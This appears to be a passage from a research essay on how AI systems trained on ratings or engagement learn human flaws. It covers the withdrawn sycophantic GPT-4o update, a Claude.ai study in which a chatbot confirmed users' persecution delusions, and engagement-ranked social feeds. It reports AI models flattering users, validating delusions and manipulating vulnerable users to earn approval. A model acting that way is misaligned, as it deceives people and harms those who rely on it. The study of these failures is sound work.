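The main limit of this work is that the users were simulated. The researchers gave the models playing vulnerable users different instructions from the others, so the flaw was built in. The experiment is good evidence of what training on flawed ratings can do, but it doesn't show how many real people give such ratings. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough, which is plausible. They also expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, though they tested only a small model. Paid annotators may be safer than users in one respect,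 because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it and so can't tailor its flattery to that person.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A milder version of this problem reached real users in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and started withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

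The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial alone, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In terms of the business-plan example, the update raised $a$. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

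Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

Those user tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so OpenAI was checking the model partly with the same kind of rating it had added to the training. If people like an answer because it flatters them, asking more people whether they like it will not reveal the problem. The experts' unease was more useful because they judged the model by a standard other than their own enjoyment.

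In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first post on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This treats the flaw as impulsiveness. It may work for the man who acts on an angry suggestion and regrets it by the weekend, but it is less likely to help with the people in the live-chat experiment, who came away more convinced that they had been right and might still be satisfied months later.

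It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data, because OpenAI changed several things at once and neither post describes a version of the update trained without those ratings. Still, the episode shows that a developer with expert testers and a written policy against sycophancy can release a sycophantic model when users approve of it.

### What happens after the thumbs-up?

Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary chatbot use on a much larger scale, analysing 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of the AI company Anthropic. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They wanted to know how often a conversation could leave someone "disempowered", which they define as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's own values.

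A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then graded the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality if the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information. It had severe potential to distort the user's actions if the user handed the chatbot many decisions in different parts of life.

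Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted views of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, which would come to 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. Severe distortions of value judgements and actions were less common, but the rate for each was still above 0.01%. Moderate or severe potential was found in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

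These figures are rough. In tests, the model's grade was within one level of a human grader's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a model that calls a moderate case severe is still within one level. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

When the chatbot distorted someone's view of reality, it mostly did so by agreeing with them, and much less often by making up information. In some long conversations, users suspected that colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them, and the chatbot answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Most of these users asked for validation and then built on it, so the conversations tended to escalate. This is a more elaborate version of what happened with the woman and her business plan, and the flaw is again self-flattery, or at least a wish to hear that one was right.

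To find out whether people approve of such conversations, the researchers used a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This doesn't prove that users preferred the harmful parts, since they rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask about their relationships might also rate more generously than people who ask for help with broken code, although Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern was consistent across subjects.

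Ratings were different when the harm seemed to have already happened. In the December sample, about 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had come to hold a distorted belief. Some of these users had cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages or ended relationships because of the belief. Most still believed it. In the rated sample, such conversations also got more thumbs-up than average.

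In another 0.018% of the December conversations, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message the chatbot wrote for them, and many regretted it immediately. Some said "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." In the rated sample, conversations with signs of such actions got far fewer thumbs-up than average, partly by definition, because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for.

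Still, the contrast suggests that waiting longer before asking for a rating would help with impulse more than with self-flattery. Someone who sends a rash message soon learns what harm it did him, and a later rating can reflect that. But if a chatbot agreed with him that his neighbours were spying on him, he learns nothing comparable and goes on approving of it. Even with impulse, many people who regret a message never return to the conversation to say so.

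Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, favoured disempowering answers, as users apparently did. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. If the model had favoured disempowering answers, their share among the selected answers would have risen as the sets grew, but it stayed roughly the same. The preference model therefore neither amplified nor removed the flaw, and it sometimes selected a disempowering answer when a better one was available.

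Signs of potential harm became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially from about June 2025. The researchers couldn't identify a cause, so the increase can't be attributed to training on approval. More vulnerable people may have started using the chatbot or rating it, or users may have become more willing to confide in it.

### How do developers measure sycophancy now?

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when user tests looked good. Anthropic also tests for sycophancy as part of its alignment assessment, according to the system card published with Claude Opus 4.5.

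One common method is an automated audit, in which one AI model plays the user in many conversations and another grades the answers. According to *Protecting well being of users*, a copy of a post by Anthropic, the company's 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had results on user wellbeing comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8.

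These tests are weak evidence of how sycophantic current chatbots are, because developers ran them on their own models and compared each model with an earlier one. A model can be far less sycophantic than its predecessor and still agree with users more often than a sensible friend would. Cheng and colleagues' comparison with human answers is more informative, but the models they tested are no longer the newest. Audits may also miss sycophancy aimed at a few people. The model that harmed 2% of its users would pass any audit in which the simulated users all resembled the other 98%.

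### Taking people at their word

A chatbot that never flattered anyone could still go wrong by doing exactly what people told it to do. The argument for this rests mostly on examples, because none of the experiments above trained a system to follow instructions literally, and Ellis and Huang's experiment with written prompts is about lotteries.

Instructions are usually incomplete. Ellis and Huang's traveller, for example, asks for the cheapest flight. Suppose each hour of travel is as bad for him as losing \$10. A \$1,200 flight that takes 24 hours then has a full cost of \$1,440, and a \$1,150 flight that takes 27 hours has a full cost of \$1,420. If the agent finds only these two, it books the cheaper ticket, which is also the better one for him. A more thorough agent also finds a 50-hour flight for \$1,100 and books it, which raises the full cost to \$1,600. His instruction was good enough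 when the agent found only a few ordinary flights, but it became harmful when the agent searched harder.

The closest real evidence comes from people who regretted sending messages the chatbot had written for them. Many users in the Claude.ai study asked what to say to a partner or a date, and the chatbot gave them exact wording, sometimes telling them how many hours to wait before sending it. It did what they asked, but they had not thought to ask for a message that sounded like them, and some noticed this only after sending it. Acting on impulse made this worse, since a person who had slept on the draft might have spotted the problem. Sharma and colleagues stress that this kind of delegation is not always harmful, and many people are probably glad of the help.

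People can also describe themselves as they would like to be. ChatGPT lets users write standing instructions that apply to every conversation. A man might write that he wants ruthless criticism and no excuses, because he likes to think of himself as someone who can take it. An assistant that follows this to the letter will be just as ruthless on the evening he loses his job. Similarly, a typical gym member might tell his assistant to book as many classes as he expects to attend. If he overestimates by as much as DellaVigna and Malmendier found, he will miss about five classes a month. At \$15 for each missed class, that would cost him about \$75. The assistant gets the flaw directly from the user's description of himself, without any rating or reward.

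Sometimes, though, people need an assistant to obey them literally. If the smoker writes one morning, "Never order cigarettes for me, whatever I say at night," an assistant that sticks to those words protects him from his own impulse. But he may have written them only to look good to his wife, who is reading over his shoulder, and an assistant that always obeys will treat them just as it would a considered decision. The assistant could second-guess him instead, but Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering him, however good its intentions.

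OpenAI's written principles for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy. A model update it released in April 2025 was sycophantic anyway, and OpenAI concluded that it also needed strong tests to back up its stated goals. In this case, the principle was sound, but the rewards used in training overrode it. If developers get better at making models follow written principles, any mistakes in those principles will matter more.

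OpenAI has also said it is exploring ways to build broader, democratic feedback into ChatGPT's default behaviour. People who propose rules for everyone's chatbot give up nothing by answering, and may be answering in front of others. They may also be less sure of their principles than they sound, like the Swedes in the park who argued for the opposite of moral statements they had just endorsed. Someone could vote for a chatbot that never flatters, then give it a thumbs-down for criticising his business plan. A developer who used such votes to write the rules and such ratings to train the model would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

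## What does an AI pick up when it is trained on behaviour?

A developer who distrusts both votes and thumbs-ups can train a system on engagement instead, as social media companies already do. Their ranking algorithms mostly choose items they predict will get views, clicks and watch time, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). But some engagement comes from poor self-control, as Allcott and colleagues found with phone apps.

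### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping that he will move it somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be fine.

Kleinberg and colleagues model someone scrolling through a feed as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability $p$. If it does, she goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether she stays. They call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content.

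The reflective self gets an average benefit of $v$ from each item until she has had enough. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that she would still benefit from another. With every item she also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time.

A visit therefore has two phases. In the first she still benefits from the feed, and this lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. In the second she has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, which adds another $p/(1-p)$ items. Her expected session length is

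$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

She benefits only from the items in the first phase but pays for all of them with her time, so her expected net benefit is

$$S = \frac{v}{1-q} - W\,T$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. She knows how the impulsive self behaves, and stays away if $S$ is below zero.

Suppose $v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, so she wants five items per visit on average. The table shows the effect of making the content more moreish with everything else fixed.

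| Moreishness ($p$) | Items per visit | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | None, because she quits | 0 |

If a platform gradually raised $p$, her sessions would double in length, and then she would abruptly stop using it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement always gives the user zero net benefit. In this example, she views ten items per visit and would be just as well off if she had never opened the app.

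Now suppose the platform keeps $p$ at 0 and finds content that interests her for longer, which raises $q$ to 0.9. Her sessions again last ten items, but her net benefit is 10. Session length alone can't distinguish this platform from the one that hooked her.

### Why good intentions are not enough

In this model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users better off, but that it can observe only what they do. The developer of a free browser plug-in that re-ranks people's feeds for their own good would have the same problem if he could see only their activity. A company that sells advertising has an extra reason to prefer long sessions, but giving up advertising wouldn't help it work out which long sessions were good for people.

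A platform can't solve the problem by avoiding moreish content either, because moreish items may also be more worthwhile. Suppose that an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that $v = 2 + 0.8p$. At $p = 0.5$ each item is worth 2.4, and she views six items for a net benefit of 6, compared with 5 when nothing hooks her. Above $p = 0.5$, she loses more from the unwanted items than she gains from the better content. Her net benefit reaches zero when $p$ is just under 0.9, which is again where engagement is highest.

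Engagement can mislead even when the user has no impulsive self. Someone who wants to fix a dripping tap could watch a few short videos or a long, slow series. Suppose the long series raises $q$ from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers $v$ from 2 to 1.2. She now watches ten videos instead of five, and her net benefit falls from 5 to 2. More self-control wouldn't help her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, maximising engagement selects the wrong content only if that content is more moreish than the best content for the user, or if it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item.

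The model is theoretical, and one of its assumptions is probably too favourable to platforms. It assumes that the user predicts her own behaviour correctly and quits once visits stop being worthwhile. The gym members in DellaVigna and Malmendier's study did not predict their behaviour so well. A naive user might keep opening the app because she expects to view five items each time. At $p = 0.9$ she would view 14 and lose 4 units per visit, and the platform would have no sudden departure to alert it to the problem. The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the ones that count, which is a value judgement. And it leaves out habit, which mattered in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment.

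### What do real feeds learn to favour?

Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than 10 million posts from January 2024 that linked to news sites on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. Fact-checkers, journalists and academics had rated the quality of the sites. The researchers compared each user's posts with one another, so that differences in popularity between users would not affect the result.

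A user's links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than the same user's links to the highest-quality sites. The pattern was similar on every platform, including Mastodon, which doesn't rank posts by engagement. So ranking algorithms can't fully explain it, and Mosleh and colleagues suggest that users' own preferences may be a cause. High-quality news still got far more engagement in total, because people posted much more of it.

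As with flattery, a system that maximised engagement would turn this small difference into a consistent preference for low-quality links. Real platforms don't seem to go that far. On X, the only platform with data on views, low quality was a fifth as strongly associated with views as with engagement.

It isn't clear which human flaw a system would learn from counts of likes and reshares, because the counts don't show why people responded. Likes and reshares are visible to others, so people may use them to signal which side they are on. They may also share a false story because they believe it, or react to an alarming headline before thinking.

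The evidence on toxic posts points more clearly to impulse. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Mateusz Stalinski and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms, saw fewer advertisements and moved some of their activity to other sites. In a separate survey experiment, toxic content made people curious, which increased their engagement. People who open a furious argument out of curiosity may not want to see another, but a system that learns from their clicks will show them more.

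Anger can mislead a system in a similar way. A 2026 audit of X found that its feed gave replies far more weight than likes, so people who replied angrily saw more of what had angered them, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. The article adds that, according to a former head of product, the company has since changed this.

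Outside researchers can rarely control a platform's algorithm, but Bluesky lets them build their own feeds. A team from Northwestern University and the University of Chicago recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another put the newest posts first. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

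Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that moral outrage and political content were roughly 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it. After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did, which suggests that clicks are not a good guide to what people enjoy. Reducing toxic content did not spoil the experience, at least for these users, who leaned left. The diversified feed changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which of them people liked.

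A feed can also use some people's behaviour to choose what others see. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), people clicked on and highlighted items in personalised lists of news. When the ranking gave more weight to engagement and personalisation, the content that people with extreme views consumed became more popular. A moderate reader of such a feed may see articles that reflect other people's impulses more than her own.

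### Do engagement-ranked feeds do lasting harm?

These studies are good evidence that ranking by engagement changes what people see. The evidence that it changes people themselves is weaker.

In the Bluesky experiment, people with the engagement feed came to think their network was more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. But their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly from the others'. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found a larger effect in four studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated social network. Engagement ranking led them to overestimate how normal it was to post moralising and emotional political content, which affected how much of it they intended to post. Stating an intention in a simulation has no consequences, so the field result is probably the better guide to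 behaviour.

Effects on mood also seem to fade. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes experiments that changed how many hostile partisan posts people saw on X. People felt angrier and sadder while using the feed if they saw more of these posts, and less so if they saw fewer. After the experiments ended, the researchers found no significant difference in emotions. Neither change to the feed measurably affected how many times a day people used X.

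Results on political attitudes are mixed. In large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, researchers switched people to chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources, and found no effect on polarization. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment on X in 2023. Switching users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and moved their political opinions in a conservative direction, but didn't change how they felt about the two parties' supporters.

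The most ambitious of these experiments lasted six months, during and after the 2024 American election campaign. Stray and colleagues recruited 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. Some kept the platforms' own ranking of their feeds, while a browser extension gave the others one of five alternatives. These promoted or added content such as compassionate posts, news from credible sources, or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

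On average, the alternatives slightly reduced affective polarization, the tendency to like one's own political side and dislike the other, by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between how warmly people felt towards the two sides shrank by about 1.5 points. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

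People with the improved feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the difference came from two of the feeds, one that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. Both replaced some content with posts from accounts people didn't follow, and Stray and colleagues suggest that this may have removed things people valued. This qualifies the Bluesky result, because a feed that is better for society, or that an expert would consider healthier, isn't always one that its users would prefer on reflection.

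The effects on time spent were also small. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so X's own ranking did not maximise the time these people spent there. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the platform finds the most engaging content available, but real platforms may fall well short of that.

The researchers could change feeds only on desktop computers, although people mostly use social media on their phones. They also changed feeds only for individual users, so the people who write the posts had no reason to write differently. The researchers expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, which is plausible but untested.

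Some improvements may also depend on making a platform less engaging. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) uses simulations based on a large experiment to estimate the effect of filling part of each feed with randomly chosen posts. If at least 80% of the feed were random, users who tend to share toxic content would share much less of it, mainly because they would use the platform less.

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that the public debate makes stronger claims than the evidence supports. They call it a misperception that the average person sees a lot of problematic content, that algorithms are largely responsible for it, or that social media is a primary cause of polarization. The experiments above mostly support their caution about large effects on attitudes, although six months is too short to rule out slow changes.

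Still, a system can pass on a flaw without changing anyone's politics or lasting mood. For example, it can waste an hour of someone's time by keeping them scrolling after they have had enough.

### Chatbots that keep people talking

Developers can also select chatbot replies for engagement. An early example comes from Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) calls engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise in such a chatbot.

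They trained a separate reward model to predict how users would respond to a reply, rather than retraining the chatbot itself, which was based on GPT-J, a small language model by today's standards. The chatbot wrote four possible replies each time, and the app showed the user the one the reward model scored highest.

One experiment compared three reward models over 30 days. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button to get a different one, and the third whether both would happen. The table compares the chatbot using each reward model with the same chatbot using none.

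| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding an AI for replies that kept the conversation going made conversations much longer, but rewarding it for replies that people accepted increased return visits about twice as much. The return figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

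The two-selves model offers one explanation. A person can send another message on impulse, just as they might scroll to the next item. Asking for a different reply involves at least a brief judgement that the first one wasn't good enough. Someone who comes back after a month has had plenty of chances to decide that the app isn't worth her time.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether anyone was better off. A lonely man might return every day because the conversations comfort him, or because they have become a habit that keeps him from calling his friends. He counts as a retained user either way. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that a chatbot could also win return visits by flattering people, so a system trained to increase return visits can pick up self-flattery as well as impulse.

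Engagement also depends on things unrelated to what the chatbot writes, such as how quickly it replies. Conversations became 3% shorter when the researchers delayed replies by one second, and 6% shorter when they delayed them by two.

### The case for behavioural data

The strongest practical argument for learning from behaviour is that behavioural data is plentiful. Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveying users typically produces orders of magnitude less data than observing them. Chai asked for ratings on only 5% of replies, and 84.3% of the ratings it received were the top mark, which left little to learn from. Selecting replies that were likely to get the top mark had no clear effect on conversation length. But Chai could collect behavioural data on every reply, and conversations became longer as it trained the reward model on more of this data.

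Behaviour also seems harder to fake than stated preferences, at least when it takes time. A man can say in a survey that he loves long documentaries, but he would have to spend hours watching them to fake that preference in his viewing history. A system that learns from his reading can also recommend romance novels that he may be too embarrassed to say he likes. This argument is much weaker for likes and reshares, which take a second and are visible to other people.

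Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit if no content strongly tempts the user to keep scrolling and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose no item triggers a user's impulse to keep scrolling more than 10% of the time, and the average value of an item always lies within 0.1 of 2. If the best feed for her gives sessions of five items, worth about 5 units to her, their result implies that the most engaging feed is worth at most about 1.2 units less. But a platform can't observe whether its content meets these conditions.

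Other behaviour can help an AI tell whether people enjoy content or are only hooked on it. If a platform suggests a break, people who are still enjoying themselves will probably carry on, but those who are only hooked may leave. If many people leave at the breaks, the content is probably moreish.

Return visits can be informative for a similar reason, because people differ in how much their time is worth. In the earlier example with $v = 2$ and $q = 0.8$, suppose that the time spent on each item is worth 1 unit to half of the users and 1.2 to the other half. When $p = 0$, everyone visits and views five items on average. When $p = 0.8$, sessions last nine items, but the users whose time is worth more now get $10 - 1.2 \times 9 = -0.8$ from a visit, so they quit. A platform that looked only at the people who still visited would see sessions grow from five items to nine. If it also counted those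 who had left, it would see average use fall from 5 items to 4.5.

This works only if people decide for themselves whether to come back. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that someone who comes across a platform's content on another site has no chance to reflect and refuse the visit. A notification during dinner may have much the same effect. Habit, or a friend waiting for a reply, can also bring people back.

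Return visits are slow to measure. Irvine and colleagues usually tested a new reward model for about twelve hours and ran a thirty-day test only if it had lengthened conversations more than the previous best model. A model that rewarded replies people accepted would probably have failed the twelve-hour test, even though it increased return visits twice as much as the model that kept people talking.

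## What do direct comparisons of the two targets find?

The Chai experiments compared one kind of behaviour with another, so they don't show whether a developer would do better to ask people what they want. Three other studies, on tweets, Facebook posts and lotteries, collected both statements and behaviour from the same people. Their results seem at first to conflict over which target is better.

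### Tweets people respond to and tweets they want

High engagement with angry posts doesn't by itself show that ranking algorithms take advantage of people's impulses. People may have chosen to follow angry accounts, or they may like the angriest posts from the accounts they follow and have no way to ask for more of them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tried to separate these possibilities by asking people about individual tweets.

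In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each of them. Twitter's algorithm that spring predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. If it was political, they also said which side it leaned towards and whether it was hostile to the other side.

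The table shows how the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected differed from the newest tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the newest tweets varied.

| What participants reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | Not asked | +0.24 |
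| The reader's opinion of the other political side | Not asked | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average tweet in Twitter's ranking angrier than about 68% of the newest tweets. Readers felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, with Twitter's ranking. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test which rankings bring people back.

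People wanted the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking slightly more than the newest ones, so engagement does carry some information about what they want. But they wanted the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen with no ranking, even though Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the newest tweets first.

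The readers' own politics could have affected their judgements of who was angry or hostile. To check this, Milli and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 the same questions about the tweets and got similar results. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The study also looked at only one point in time. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them, so it probably had some influence on the newest tweets too.

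### A feed ranked by what people say

The researchers then used the answers to simulate a different feed. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. Each person's simulated feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty they had judged, with ties broken at random.

This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's ranking. Its political tweets were also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of that reduction came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

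For example, suppose a Democrat's twenty tweets include a Republican mocking Democrats and a Democrat mocking Republicans. If she says no to the first and yes to the second, the new feed will be less hostile overall, but all the remaining hostility will be aimed at Republicans. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the new feed and Twitter's ranking in how the tweets affected readers' opinions of the two sides.

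This part of the study was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to the analysis before they saw the data. The pool of twenty tweets was very small, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them. A reader who would welcome a polite argument from the other side couldn't choose one if her pool contained only insults. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have enjoyed it or kept coming back.

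### Newer evidence from X

Twitter, now called X, has since reportedly changed how it weighs replies, so the 2023 results may no longer hold.

Later data suggest something similar, though. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They measured a different kind of stated preference, asking people about their general values instead of particular posts. A language model labelled each post in the feeds with the values it expressed, from a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and preserving nature.

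The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the order in which the feed promoted them. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. People mostly followed accounts whose posts fitted their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values X's algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the person's own.

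The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A repeat of the study again found a clear mismatch for Democrats, but a slight positive correlation for Republicans. So the evidence that the feed worked against people's stated values is fairly strong only for Democrats.

Likes and reposts fitted people's values reasonably well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but replies had almost no relation to them, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people, especially Democrats, reply to posts they disagree with, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts.

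Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but the code Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an annoying post will provoke a woman into replying, and no chance that she will like it. With a weight of 27, the post scores 0.27. A post she has a 20% chance of liking and no chance of replying to scores 0.20, so the feed ranks it lower.

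Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and their data on individual behaviour include only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If they are right, some of the gap between people's stated values and what X showed them came from the company's choice of which behaviour to count. A ranking based on reposts would also have followed revealed preferences, but would probably have matched stated values better.

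### Do hurried choices carry more prejudice?

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) propose a more general reason why some behaviour is a poor guide to people's preferences. People acting automatically rely on gut responses and stereotypes, which influence them less when they take time to think. An algorithm that learns from quick choices should therefore pick up more prejudice than one that learns from slow choices, even if the same people make both. The researchers treat the slow choice as the person's preference, but accept that nobody can be certain of a person's "true" preferences.

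They express the idea in a formula for the chance that someone clicks on a post:

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u(1 - b g)}}$$

Here $u$ is how much the person values the post, and $g$ is 1 if it comes from someone outside her own group and 0 if it comes from someone inside it. The strength of her automatic bias is $b$, which is larger when she chooses quickly. (The formula makes sense only for posts she values. If $u$ were negative, the bias would make her more likely to click on an outsider's post.)

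Suppose a white woman values a white friend's post at 1 and a Black friend's post at 1.5. If she thinks before clicking, so that $b = 0$, she clicks on the white friend's post 73% of the time and the Black friend's post 82% of the time. If she scrolls quickly and $b = 0.5$, she clicks on the Black friend's post only 68% of the time. A feed that ranks by clicks will then put the white friend's post on top, although she would rather see the Black friend's.

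An algorithm can also make a bias more consistent than it was in the people it learned from. A user's click depends on many things the algorithm doesn't observe, such as their mood or a joke in the post. To predict the click, the algorithm averages over similar posts and similar users. This removes much of the random variation, so a small group difference can affect the ranking every time. Averaging can also give an unbiased user a biased feed because of how other people clicked.

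### The film experiments

To test the theory, Agan and colleagues asked 981 people to choose four films from a list. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a particular race and gender. Participants expected a link to watch one of the films they chose. Half of the experiment put people under time pressure by giving them five minutes, telling them this wasn't much, and showing them a clock that counted down in milliseconds. In the other half, people had fifteen minutes and a clock that counted in minutes.

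Without time pressure, people were about 1 percentage point more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone of their own race or gender, a difference that may be due to chance. With time pressure, the difference was about 3 points. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first ranked films recommended by a person's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, and the second ranked them about 1 place higher.

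A second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to reconcile with the theory. Their preference for their own group was 0.5 points with time pressure and 0.8 points without it, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Yet the algorithms trained on these choices favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 places when the choices were made with time pressure and 1.9 places when they were made without it.

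Agan and colleagues see this as evidence that an algorithm can reveal a bias too small to detect in the raw choices. That is possible, but an algorithm also learns chance patterns in its training data and applies them just as consistently. The second experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that hurrying makes people more biased. Agan (2025), in a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, planned a larger test with 1,600 white men, designed to detect the extra 2.1 points of bias under time pressure that the first experiment had found.

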